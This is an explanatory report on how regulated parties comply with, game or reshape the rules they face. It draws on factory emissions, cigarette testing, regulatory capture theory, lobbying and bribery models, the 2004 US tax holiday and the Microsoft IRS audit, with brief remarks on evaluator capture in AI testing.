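# Oversight regimes where shaping the rules is cheaper than following them

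## What is the difference between following a rule, gaming it and changing it?

Tax agencies, courts, environmental inspectors, social media platforms and the organisations that test AI models all judge somebody's conduct against a standard. An *overseer* is whoever sets, measures or enforces the standard. The *overseen party* is whoever has to meet it, such as a company, a platform's user, an AI developer or, in some tests, an AI system. The *criterion* is the standard itself, meaning everything that decides what counts as passing, including the rule's wording, the number in it, the exemptions and the procedure for measuring.

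People subject to a rule can try to change it instead of obeying it. A company that dislikes an emission limit can lobby for a higher one, which may cost far less than building a cleaner plant. To understand when this happens and what an overseer could do about it, we first have to distinguish changing an unwelcome rule from following it or gaming it.

### Four responses to a costly rule

An imaginary factory burns coal and sends 10,000 cubic metres of gas up its chimney every hour. Each cubic metre carries 80 milligrams of soot, so the town downwind gets 800 grams an hour. The regulator wants the town to breathe less soot and sets a limit of 50 milligrams per cubic metre. An inspector measures the concentration at the chimney mouth.

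The owner can comply by fitting a filter that catches half the soot, which brings the reading down to 40 and the town's share down to 400 grams an hour, as the regulator intended. Or the owner can break the rule and hide it, for example by writing false figures in the log or by running the furnace without the filter at night, when the inspector is at home. This works only if nobody finds out.

*Gaming* a rule means meeting its letter while defeating its purpose, without changing the rule. The limit concerns soot per cubic metre, so the owner installs a fan that blows another 10,000 cubic metres of clean air into the chimney every hour. The same 800 grams of soot now leave in 20,000 cubic metres of gas, and the inspector measures 40 milligrams per cubic metre. The reading is accurate and the factory passes, although the town breathes as much soot as before.

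Finally, the owner can leave the furnace and the chimney alone and lobby the regulator to raise the limit. If the regulator raises it to 100, a reading of 80 passes. This is *shaping*, which means getting the criterion, or the overseer's power to apply it, changed so that existing conduct passes or the overseer no longer pursues it. The *cost of shaping* is everything the owner must spend or risk to get that change, from lobbyists' fees to the chance of a scandal. Whether shaping is the owner's best option depends on how that cost compares with the cost of the filter, the fan or getting caught.

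Real cases mix these responses, as cigarettes show. The legal maximum per cigarette is 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, according to *Comparison between WHO Intense method and ISO method* (2023) from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. A smoking machine takes the official reading, using a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filter, and air entering through them dilutes the smoke, much as the fan does in the factory. Smokers block some of the holes and take larger, more frequent puffs than the machine. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a paper on cigarettes sold in Australia, calls this compensation, meaning that people adjust how they smoke until they get the nicotine they want. When RIVM tested 100 cigarettes with a more intensive method, some levels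 were more than 20 times higher than under the ISO method.

Whether this is only gaming depends on who wrote the ISO method. In 2018 the Netherlands left the international committee that advises on these measurements because eight of its ten members represented the tobacco industry (Tobacco Reporter, *Dutch retreat*, 2018). Bialous and Yach (2001), in *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, argued from internal company documents that the smoking-machine standards all descend from a method the industry had developed by itself. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, disputes this and accuses them of relying on a few selective quotations from company memos. If Bialous and Yach are right, the companies shaped the test and then sold products that did well on it, but if Baker is right, the holes are closer to plain gaming of a test that has a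 technical defence.

The test is part of the rule. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to take filter cigarettes off the market, and a court in Rotterdam agreed that the ISO method took too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The case went to appeal and then to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to that court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation has had access to the ISO standards and so cannot rely on any other method. A cigarette therefore complies if its emissions are within the limit when a machine measures them by the ISO method.

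### The points at which a criterion can change

The factory's owner has several places to push, and the number in the rule is only the most obvious one.

| What changes | What the owner might obtain |
| --- | --- |
| The text | "Smoke" comes to mean visible smoke, so fine soot no longer counts |
| The threshold | The limit rises from 50 to 100 milligrams |
| An exemption | Furnaces already in operation need not meet the limit |
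| The test procedure | The inspector averages readings over a month that includes idle days |
| The checker's powers | Inspectors may no longer enter without notice |
| The choice of who checks | The owner picks and pays the testing firm |

The last two rows are easy to miss because they leave the smoke limit as strict as before. A weak checker can appeal to the companies it checks. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads. The courts had by then limited the commission so much that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", Olney wrote, yet it satisfied the public demand for supervision. He also predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' view of things. Carpenter and Moss (2014), who quote the letter in *Preventing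 Regulatory Capture*, warn that many later writers have treated this prediction as proof that it did.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that arises when evaluators depend for revenue on the companies whose AI models they evaluate. It compares them to the big audit firms and to the credit-rating agencies, which before 2008 were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. A testing firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, whatever limit the rule sets.

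### Managing the evidence

Overseers act on what they see, and the overseen party often supplies much of it. *Managing the evidence* means influencing what the overseer sees so that conduct looks better than it is. It overlaps with concealment, but it need not involve a breach or a false statement. For example, the factory's owner might pay for air monitors that give accurate readings but put them all upwind of the chimney.

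Suppose the regulator skips this year's inspection because of these readings. The owner has only made the factory look clean, and the limit is still 50. Now suppose the regulator is reviewing the limit, takes the readings to mean that the town's air can bear more soot, and raises the limit to 100. Here managing the evidence has become shaping, because the evidence led the regulator to adopt a weaker rule. The monitors and readings are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing which decision the readings influenced.

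The tobacco companies had both uses in mind. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* describes a joint committee that the heads of seven companies set up in 1977–1978. Its members took the official position that there was a "controversy" about smoking and health, and pledged to resist "strenuously" any warning label implying that smoking caused disease. Saloojee and Dagli's *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health* lists buying scientific expertise to create controversy alongside lobbying and pressing for weaker laws. Both papers give good evidence of what the companies wanted. We would also need to know what a particular government read, and why it decided as it did, to show that the doubt the companies paid for led to a softer label there.

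### Regulatory capture

The best-known theory of why industries succeed at shaping the rules comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, while many economists still assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Industries want the state on their side because it can coerce people, which no company can do. Stigler wrote that they ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. They often get these because they have more at stake than individual voters do. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, but each voter bore a small part of that and had little reason to study quotas. The oil companies had a great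 deal at stake, and an industry can offer a political party the votes and resources it needs.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He relied mainly on the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks competed less with trains. This pattern is what we would expect if farmers and railroads got the rules they wanted. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it could also reflect concern for safety, because long rail hauls may simply indicate thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Safety is harder to reconcile with the limits in Texas and Louisiana, which capped the load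 at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Within about a decade of Stigler's theory that incumbents use regulation to keep rivals out, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and other industries. That is hard to reconcile with the theory, although Stigler had allowed that not every large industry gets what it wants.

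Nearly every discussion of regulatory capture now cites Stigler's article, though he never used the phrase in it. Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated. Carpenter and Moss add that it can happen "in law or application", so an agency that quietly stops enforcing a good rule may count. They also insist that the industry must have intended the change and acted to get it, since a company can benefit from a rule it did nothing to obtain. They think observers diagnose capture far too readily, and that most capture is "weak", meaning that the influence makes a regulation worse but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation.

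Shaping is a broader notion than capture because it leaves open whether the public loses, and much of it is legal. Campos and Giovannoni (2017), in *Political institutions, lobbying and corruption*, borrow a distinction from the economists Harstad and Svensson, who define lobbying as trying to influence the people who make rules and corruption as trying to influence the people who enforce them. Corruption is often illegal, while lobbying usually is not. Using a 2005 survey of firms in 26 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, Campos and Giovannoni estimate that members of lobbying groups were 16% more likely than other firms to influence government policy, and that lobbying was more effective than corruption. The data come from interviews with managers and owners, who may misjudge their own influence.

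Shaping a criterion can serve the public. Suppose a factory fails inspection because the inspector's instrument counts steam as soot. The owner demonstrates the error to the regulator in an open hearing, the regulator corrects the test, and the factory passes. By the definition above, the owner has shaped the criterion, and the change improved it. This report therefore uses "shaping" as a neutral term, and telling harmful changes from useful ones requires separate tests.

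### Why Goodhart's law fits gaming better than shaping

People who worry about rules going wrong often cite Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had targeted a measure of money because it moved with inflation, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

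The fan in the chimney is a clear example. Before there was a limit, a chimney reading was a fair guide to how much soot a factory emitted, because nobody had a reason to blow clean air up a chimney. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns regularities like this one, which are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Once there is a limit, the fan lowers the reading from 80 to 40 while the soot stays at 800 grams an hour, so the reading is no longer a useful guide.

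Later work also treats the metric as fixed while someone chooses the conduct that scores best on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways in which people can optimise a metric so far that further optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses mathematically what happens to a goal as someone optimises a metric that stands in for it. Much depends on how often the discrepancy between the goal and the metric takes extreme values. The paper gives a case in which such values are common enough (a "heavy tail") that optimising the metric overshoots.

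By contrast, when the owner gets the limit raised to 100, the reading is still 80 and the soot is still 800 grams an hour. The measure is as good as it was, and only the pass mark has changed. An overseer checking for Goodhart's law would look at whether the readings still tracked the soot, find that they did, and conclude that nothing was wrong. The model of AI benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) can represent both problems, because it gives each test item one number for how far developers have learned to optimise against it and another for the weight it carries. Gaming raises the first number, and a developer who got the weights changed would be shaping the rules.

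One could stretch Goodhart's law to cover shaping the rules by treating the overseer's verdict as the measure. "Passed inspection" used to indicate a fairly clean factory, but it indicates less now that owners have made it their target. This account is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a failure of measurement from a failure of rule-making, and the two need different repairs. If an owner uses a fan to dilute the smoke, the regulator can limit grams per hour instead of milligrams per cubic metre. Better measurement doesn't help against an owner who can get the limit changed, and reopening the rule to deal with the fan gives that owner another chance to ask.

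## When is changing a rule cheaper than obeying it?

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) mathematically modeled the choice between obeying a rule and paying to get out of it. They wanted to explain why the United States, between 1887 and 1917, stopped leaving industrial accidents, railroad prices and unsafe food mostly to the courts and set up regulatory agencies. They argue that large firms had found it cheaper to subvert the courts than to pay what the courts might order.

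In the model, a firm escapes a rule by stopping officials from enforcing it, without changing its text. This is only one form of shaping the rules, but the arithmetic is simple, and analysis of the other forms can build on it.

### The smallest fine that works

A firm can take a precaution against accidents, such as putting guards on its machines. The precaution costs C per unit of production, so a firm that produces S units pays SC. It lowers the probability of an accident from P1 to P2. If C is 1, S is 100, P1 is 0.1 and P2 is 0.05, the firm pays 100 to cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If an accident does 3,000 worth of harm to other people, the guards prevent 150 of expected harm for 100, so the public wants them. But the firm has no reason to buy them unless somebody makes it pay for going without.

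Glaeser and Shleifer compare three ways of doing that.

Under regulation, an inspector fines the firm for missing guards, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Suppose the inspector catches an offender with probability p = 0.5. Going without guards saves the firm 100 and costs it half the fine on average, so the fine must be at least 100/0.5 = 200 to deter it. In general, the fine must be at least SC/p, where SC is the amount the firm saves by going without guards.

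Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if an accident happens and the guards were missing. A careless firm has an accident 10% of the time, so the payment must be at least SC/P1 = 100/0.1 = 1,000.

Under strict liability, the firm pays after every accident, even if it had guards. A careful firm still pays 5% of the time, so the guards reduce its chance of paying by only five percentage points. The payment must therefore be at least SC/(P1 − P2) = 100/0.05 = 2,000.

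Regulation needs the smallest fine because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that inspectors notice missing guards more often than accidents happen (p > P1). They have in mind rules that are easy to check, such as requirements for safety equipment or warning labels, where workers and customers can also report violations.

An official gets something out of enforcing the law, perhaps a promotion or a clear conscience. The firm can make enforcement unpleasant through delay, complaints to superiors, smears or donations to the official's political opponents, and the official gives up once the unpleasantness outweighs the gain. X is the amount the firm must spend to make the official give up. A firm that faces a fine above X will spend X instead of paying, so a rule works only if its smallest effective fine is below X.

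If X is 500, regulation works because the government can set the fine anywhere between 200 and 500, but neither kind of lawsuit works. If the firm then triples in size while X stays the same, regulation fails too.

| Scheme | Smallest fine if S = 100 | Smallest fine if S = 300 | Scheme works at X = 500 if S is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | 200 | 600 | 250 |
| Negligence | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
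| Strict liability | 2,000 | 6,000 | 25 |

The official is as hard to intimidate as before, but the larger firm saves 300 by going without guards, while the smaller one saved only 100. Nobody can now make the larger firm buy guards, even though an accident at its scale does three times the harm.

In the model, regulating everything can also be wasteful. Some firms are no safer with guards than without, and the inspector cannot tell which ones, so regulation makes every firm pay for guards. In the example, if more than a third of firms are like this, the wasted guards cost more than the prevented accidents would have. Strict liability avoids this waste because each firm decides for itself whether to use guards, but only where X is high enough for courts to collect.

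Comparing X with the fine makes sense if the firm spends X after being caught, but Glaeser and Shleifer describe X as an investment the firm makes before any accident. A firm that had to spend 500 in advance to avoid buying guards for 100 would buy the guards, and all three schemes would work. So their result fits pressure on a particular official in a live case better than it fits a permanent lobbying office, unless the firm expects to use the office many times.

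### Why rare, enormous fines invite subversion

Because inspections cost money and fines do not, a government could save money by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. If the inspector in the example catches only 1% of offenders, a fine of 10,000 deters as well in theory as a fine of 200 with a 50% chance of being caught, since the offender expects to lose 100 in both cases.

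But a firm facing a fine of 10,000 will spend 500 to block it, and it will do the same if the fine is raised to 20,000. Catching more offenders helps. If an inspector catches half of all offenders, deterring the firm with S = 300 takes a fine of 600, which the firm would block. If the inspector catches three quarters, a fine of 400 is enough, and that is less than the 500 the firm would spend to block it. Economists have other explanations for why governments rarely follow Becker's advice, including bankruptcy (a firm cannot pay more than it has) and fairness. No model can show how well large fines have worked against large companies in practice.

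Glaeser and Shleifer think American firms outgrew their courts in this way. An 1832 survey found only 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000, but by 1917 there were 278 with more than $20 million. By 1900, industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year. The families of workers who died received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. Contemporary critics accused Standard Oil of bribing and intimidating witnesses and pressuring judges.

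Firms fought workers' claims hard because of precedent. One claim is small compared with the cost of subverting a court, but a firm that loses one case becomes liable in every similar case later. Precedent also meant that winning a case could change the rule. According to Glaeser and Shleifer, courts under pressure from manufacturers came to hold that a worker's own carelessness, or a colleague's, freed the company from liability. After that, firms no longer had to subvert the court in such cases.

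The history fits the model only loosely. Glaeser and Shleifer admit that firms grew large years or even decades before the reforms, and they explain the delay by saying that not enough voters had yet suffered from corrupt courts. Much of their evidence on corruption comes from journalists and politicians who were campaigning for reform.

The model also implies that subversion is cheaper per unit for larger firms. If X is 500, a firm with S = 100 pays 5 per unit to escape the law and a firm with S = 300 pays less than 2. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that some of the great trusts and railroad systems may have formed partly to gain this advantage. It disappears when two large rivals fight each other, as Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould did over the Erie railroad, because judges and legislators can then sell to the higher bidder and the price rises with the stakes.

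### Are regulators any harder to subvert than courts?

Stigler had argued thirty years earlier that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, so it may seem strange to recommend regulators as a cure for corrupted courts. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in *Public Choice*, makes this objection. It argues that because firms can subvert both, neither is better in general, and the choice should depend on how the particular court or agency works.

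The model already assumes that regulators can be subverted. In the calculation above, X is the same for judges and regulators, and regulation does better only because it needs smaller fines. Subversion becomes an argument against regulation if regulators are much cheaper to subvert than judges. Suppose blocking a regulator costs 150 and blocking a court costs 2,500. Regulation then fails, because the fine it needs, 200, is more than the cost of blocking the regulator. Strict liability works, because the fine it needs, 2,000, is less than the cost of blocking the court.

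I̶t is easy to see why a regulator might be cheaper.

One agency handles every case in its industry, so a firm that wins it over is protected repeatedly, while an injured worker's lawsuit may come before any of several judges. The agency's staff may also hope to work in the industry. Glaeser and Shleifer point out, however, that regulators build careers on finding violations, and that an agency is a much stronger opponent in court than an injured worker. They add that the industries of the period fiercely opposed the new agencies, which is hard to explain if those industries expected to control them. They concede that where Stigler is right about who regulation serves, the case for having no rule is stronger.

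Their evidence from other countries is mixed. In the 1990s Poland created an independent securities commission with strict rules, and its stock market grew rapidly. The Czech Republic relied on its courts, and fraud ruined its market. This compares only two countries, but it suggests that a regulator can succeed where courts fail. Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992 that could not stand up to large enterprises. Instead, it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to get off the lists.

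In the model, the required precaution is also fixed, so a firm can block the inspector but cannot persuade the agency to accept cheaper guards. Real agencies write and revise their rules, so firms can spend money on influencing them as well as on blocking inspectors.

### A bribe must be repeated, but a changed rule lasts

In *Bribes, Lobbying and Development*, Harstad and Svensson (2011) model firms that can obey a rule, bribe an official to bend it or lobby the government to change it. They use the model to explain why firms in poor countries tend to bribe while firms in rich countries tend to lobby, and attribute the difference to how long each solution lasts. A changed rule is fairly permanent, but an official who takes a bribe this year cannot make a binding promise not to ask for another next year.

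In an invented example, obeying a rule costs a firm 100 a year, bribing an official to overlook violations costs 40 a year, and getting the rule repealed costs 600 once. At an interest rate of 10%, paying a sum every year forever is equivalent to paying ten times that sum today. Obeying therefore costs 1,000 in total, bribing 400 and lobbying 600, so the firm bribes. If the firm triples in size, obeying costs 3,000, and the official, who can see that the firm has more to lose, asks for 120 a year, or 1,200 in total. Repeal still costs 600, so the firm lobbies.

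A firm may never grow large enough for lobbying to be worthwhile. If it can grow only in small steps, and the next step would add 3 a year to its profit but 4 to the bribe, it will stay as it is. Harstad and Svensson call this a poverty trap, because firms that pay bribes invest too little to reach the size at which they would lobby instead. Harsher penalties for corruption can make the problem worse. As The Journalist's Resource's *Bribes, lobbying and development* summarises the argument, such penalties push firms towards lobbying at any given stage of development, but they also raise the bribes that officials demand, which discourages investment.

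A lasting rule change is worth extra to a firm only if the firm expects it to last. If the government will probably rewrite the rule in three years, repeal saves the small firm at most 300 in compliance costs, so paying 600 for it would not be worthwhile. *Externalities in the rent seeking strategies of lobbying and bribery* cites earlier research that found the same pattern, with firms preferring bribes where governments are short-lived or policy is unpredictable.

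The evidence for the rest of the theory is mixed. Campos and Giovannoni's *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes* found in data on about 6,000 firms that lobbying did more than corruption to explain which firms grew, even in poorer countries. This agrees with the idea that bribery holds firms back, but it also means that lobbying helps firms at lower levels of development than one might expect from the model. *Externalities in the rent seeking strategies of lobbying and bribery* found that lobbying and bribery tend to go together across countries, whereas Harstad and Svensson expect one to replace the other. I would not put much weight on that result, because the paper measures lobbying by whether people say they have contacted a government official, which covers much more than companies seeking to change rules.

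### Who pays for a change that helps everyone?

A bribe helps the firm that pays it, but repealing a rule helps every firm that was subject to it. *Externalities in the rent seeking strategies of lobbying and bribery* illustrates the difference with a queue. Someone who bribes the clerk moves ahead of the others, and the bribe is worth less as more people pay one. If someone gets the queue abolished instead, everyone benefits, including those who contributed nothing.

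Suppose a weaker rule would save each of ten factories 1,000, and the lobbying needed to get it costs 3,000. If they split the cost, each would pay 300 to save 1,000. But no factory would pay the full 3,000 by itself, and each would prefer the other nine to pay. This is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous in 1965. If four of the factories merge, the new company saves 4,000, so it will pay for the whole campaign alone.

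Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, tested this on American car dealers, using lobbying records from 27 states. After a large merger between dealers, the industry's spending on lobbying in the state rose by 55–70%, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year. A merger might coincide with a political change that makes lobbying more attractive, so they compared mergers within one state with mergers across a state border. Dealers on opposite sides of a border answer to different legislatures, so merging does not help them share the cost of lobbying. Lobbying did not rise after the cross-border mergers, which is what the free-rider theory predicts.

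Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem, and dealers' associations lobby in almost every state and year. They don't seem to have solved it completely, since mergers still made a difference. Moshary and Slattery also found that when a state association lobbied more after a merger, other dealers and regional associations became less likely to lobby on their own. The extra spending seems to have worked, since bills that the dealers favoured became 7.2 percentage points more likely to pass.

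Competition also discourages firms from lobbying. If all ten factories save money and then cut prices to compete, their customers end up with the savings. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) make this argument in *Political Power and Market Power* and report that lobbying by merging American firms rises by 15–35% after a merger, with especially strong effects when the firms were direct competitors.

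Evidence from outside the United States is less favourable. *Lobbying and the collective action problem* (Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle, 2014) used surveys of firms in up to 74 countries to test whether firms in concentrated industries, where a few companies dominate, lobby more. It found no effect, whichever control variables were included. As the car dealers example suggests, concentration may help only when the dominant firms want something from the same government, which a general measure of concentration could miss. Still, the free-rider problem evidently does not stop competitive industries from lobbying, and it hardly applies to a firm that asks for an exemption only it can use.

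### Why do firms spend so little on politics?

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock noticed that firms spend far less on changing rules than we would expect if changing them is often cheaper than obeying them. American campaigns cost about $200 million at the time, while government spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained a generation later. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate, $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. A return of $26,000 per dollar should attract many donors, yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies did not even have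 a political action committee, the kind of fund through which companies may collect donations for candidates. Legal limits do not explain why companies gave so little, since only 4% of the committees' contributions were at or near the maximum.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that contributions mostly do not buy policy. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on donations and votes in Congress, and in three out of four tests the donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support. They also ran their own test, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of how often House members voted its way. Members who received more business money did vote slightly more for business, but this could be because businesses give to members who already agree with them. When the same member's donations rose or fell over time, the member's votes did not change accordingly.

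On their account, giving to a campaign is more like giving to charity. Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. They gave $115 each on average, so they are unlikely to have expected a subsidy in return.

This undermines a common argument that rules must be cheap to change because firms spend so little compared with what they gain. If the money changed no votes, it did not buy the gains, and comparing the two does not show what changing a rule costs. Rules may still be cheap to change, though. Ansolabehere and colleagues studied campaign contributions, and firms also hire lobbyists, fund research and sue. The studies they reviewed looked almost entirely at recorded votes, but a legislator can help a company by adding an exemption to a bill long before the final vote, and an agency can change a test procedure without any vote in Congress.

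More money goes to lobbying than to corporate campaign giving. Moshary and Slattery put lobbying at about $2 billion a year in the states and about twice that at the federal level. This is still small next to the sums at stake, but spending in proportion to the stakes makes no sense if the lobbying will probably fail. If an exemption is worth $10 million and lobbying raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point, the lobbying is worth $100,000, and a firm that spends more is wasting money. Moshary and Slattery cite a study of energy policy which found that lobbying had only a small effect on whether bills passed but returned around 130%, an excellent return, though far below what the sugar figures imply.

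A firm that lobbies and fails must still obey the rule, so lobbying makes financial sense only when it costs much less than obeying. To measure how often that happens, researchers need to know what a rule change was worth and what firms spent to get it. Tax breaks are among the few changes for which researchers can find both figures.

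## How have companies changed tax rules they would otherwise have had to meet?

In 2004, American companies owed US tax of up to 35% on foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. That year's American Jobs Creation Act gave them a one-time tax holiday that lowered the rate to at most 5.25%. Tax Notes counts 843 companies that used it, and they brought back $312 billion.

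Companies had lobbied for that lower rate. Later, after the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pursued Microsoft with unusual force, the company's allies got Congress to limit the agency's powers. After Congress passed a minimum tax on large corporations in 2022, companies persuaded the Treasury to soften the detailed rules for calculating it.

### What did lobbying for the 2004 tax holiday return?

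Tax returns are confidential, so researchers can rarely calculate what a company gained from a change in tax law. The tax holiday was an exception because it was brief and companies disclosed in audited accounts how much they had brought home. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found usable figures for 476 companies in those accounts. They then searched lobbying records by hand and identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the lower rate. These 93 spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, more than $220 for every dollar spent.

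The drug maker Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying for a tax holiday and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

If the tax holiday was worth $62.5 billion to the 93 companies, the $282.7 million they spent only had to raise its chance of passing by about half a percentage point for them to break even.

But the holiday was probably worth less to them than $62.5 billion. That sum is the difference between the tax they paid and the tax they would have owed had they brought the same money home at the full rate, which most of them had chosen not to do. A company that leaves $100 abroad rather than pay $35 to bring it home must expect to lose less than $35 by leaving it there. When the tax falls to $5.25, the company gains at most $29.75 and may gain much less.

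The study also covers only one campaign, which succeeded. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether the return was normal, because it is usually impossible to estimate the direct benefit of lobbying. Circumstances in 2004 were unusually favourable. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) recounts that the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal. In March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5% tariff on certain American goods, and it planned to add a percentage point every month. Repealing the subsidy would stop the tariffs and save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies began proposing ways to spend the savings. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, formed a coalition for the tax holiday. Exporters with little money abroad lobbied instead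 for a tax break on domestic manufacturing, and Congress passed both.

In 2011, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to lobby for a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up in March 2012, when they saw that Congress had little interest. A study of that campaign would have found no return. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) notes that only about 10% of publicly traded American companies lobby on their own behalf. If the rest stay out because they expect to gain nothing, estimates of the return on lobbying based on companies that do lobby will be too high for companies in general.

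The $220 figure is an average, but a company deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate this for 511 politically active companies with operations abroad, using the growth in each company's lobbying between the 2001–2002 and 2003–2004 sessions of Congress. Because companies also lobby about other things, the researchers needed a variable that would affect spending on the tax holiday without directly affecting how much money a company brought home. They used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the company had given most in the earlier session, reasoning that a conservative ally already favours lower taxes and needs less persuading. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million of tax saved, about a seventh of the average return. The researchers regard even this as an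 upper bound.

However, the $32 figure is hard to interpret as the return on a company's own lobbying, because the holiday was open to every company with foreign profits, including those that had never lobbied. More lobbying by Eli Lilly could make the law more likely to pass or improve its terms, but it could not get Eli Lilly a lower rate than its competitors. Comparing companies that all faced the same law cannot show whether lobbying affected its passage. The figure may also partly reflect that companies with more to gain lobbied harder.

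The companies that did not lobby also benefited. Of the $298 billion that 476 companies brought home, the 93 that lobbied accounted for $208 billion. At the same saving per dollar, the other 383 saved about $27 billion. Some may have contributed through trade associations, but many were probably free riders. The campaign still went ahead because the largest companies had enough at stake to pay for it even if others did not contribute.

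Broader evidence on whether lobbying benefits companies is mixed. *Lobbying and Taxes*, which covers all American companies with publicly available accounts, found that those that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. *Is lobbying valuable* found that lobbying companies were worth less, even after allowing for which companies choose to lobby. Both could be true if lobbying lowers tax bills but managers also spend on politics in ways that don't benefit shareholders.

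Congress required companies to use the money they brought home under the tax holiday for investment and jobs in the United States, not to buy back their own shares or pay their executives. But a company could spend that money on a factory it already planned to build and give shareholders the money it had set aside for the factory. Chen and colleagues cite research by Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, who found that each dollar brought home raised payouts to shareholders by 60 to 92 cents. Chen and colleagues also cite a study that found little change in payouts among companies that already had enough cash, but no increase in those companies' domestic investment either. So companies that had shaped the tax rate seem to have then gamed the condition on how they could use the money.

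The holiday also gave companies a reason to keep profits abroad and wait for the next one. By 2017, Microsoft had $142 billion abroad and calculated that it would owe $45 billion in tax if it brought the money home. At the end of that year, Congress made companies pay tax on their accumulated foreign profits, but at a one-time rate of 8% to 15.5%, and Microsoft owed $18 billion.

### The Microsoft audit

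One of the deals Microsoft used to move profits out of reach of US tax led to the largest audit, by dollar amount, in IRS history. In *When the IRS got tough on Microsoft, the tech giant got tougher*, Kiel (2020) reconstructed the dispute for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica from court documents, public records and interviews with IRS employees.

Microsoft had a factory in Puerto Rico where about 85 people copied Windows and Office onto CDs. In 2005, Microsoft sold a new Puerto Rican subsidiary the rights to its software for North and South America. By the IRS's calculation, the subsidiary would pay the parent company about $31 billion over ten years and receive almost $70 billion in profits. Puerto Rico would tax the $39 billion difference at close to zero, instead of the American rate of 35%. The accounting firm KPMG had designed the structure and negotiated the rate with the Puerto Rican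 government, in return for a promise of 46 more jobs.

When a company sells something to its own subsidiary, tax rules require a price that unrelated parties might have agreed on. The IRS often loses these "transfer pricing" cases because, to show that a price is wrong, it has to understand the company's business about as well as the company does. It thought it had good evidence against Microsoft, which had assumed 4% annual growth when it set the price for such a deal, while telling investors to expect 10% to 12%. A Microsoft executive had also called the deal "a pure tax play".

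The team that took over the audit in 2011–2012 used three powers that the IRS had rarely or never used:

- It told Microsoft that it might send the case straight to court, bypassing the agency's own Office of Appeals.
- It paid a private law firm, Quinn Emanuel, $2.2 million to help, and one of the firm's lawyers questioned Microsoft employees.
- It issued a "designated summons" for documents and interviews. With a judge's approval, such a summons stops the clock on the legal deadline for finishing an audit.

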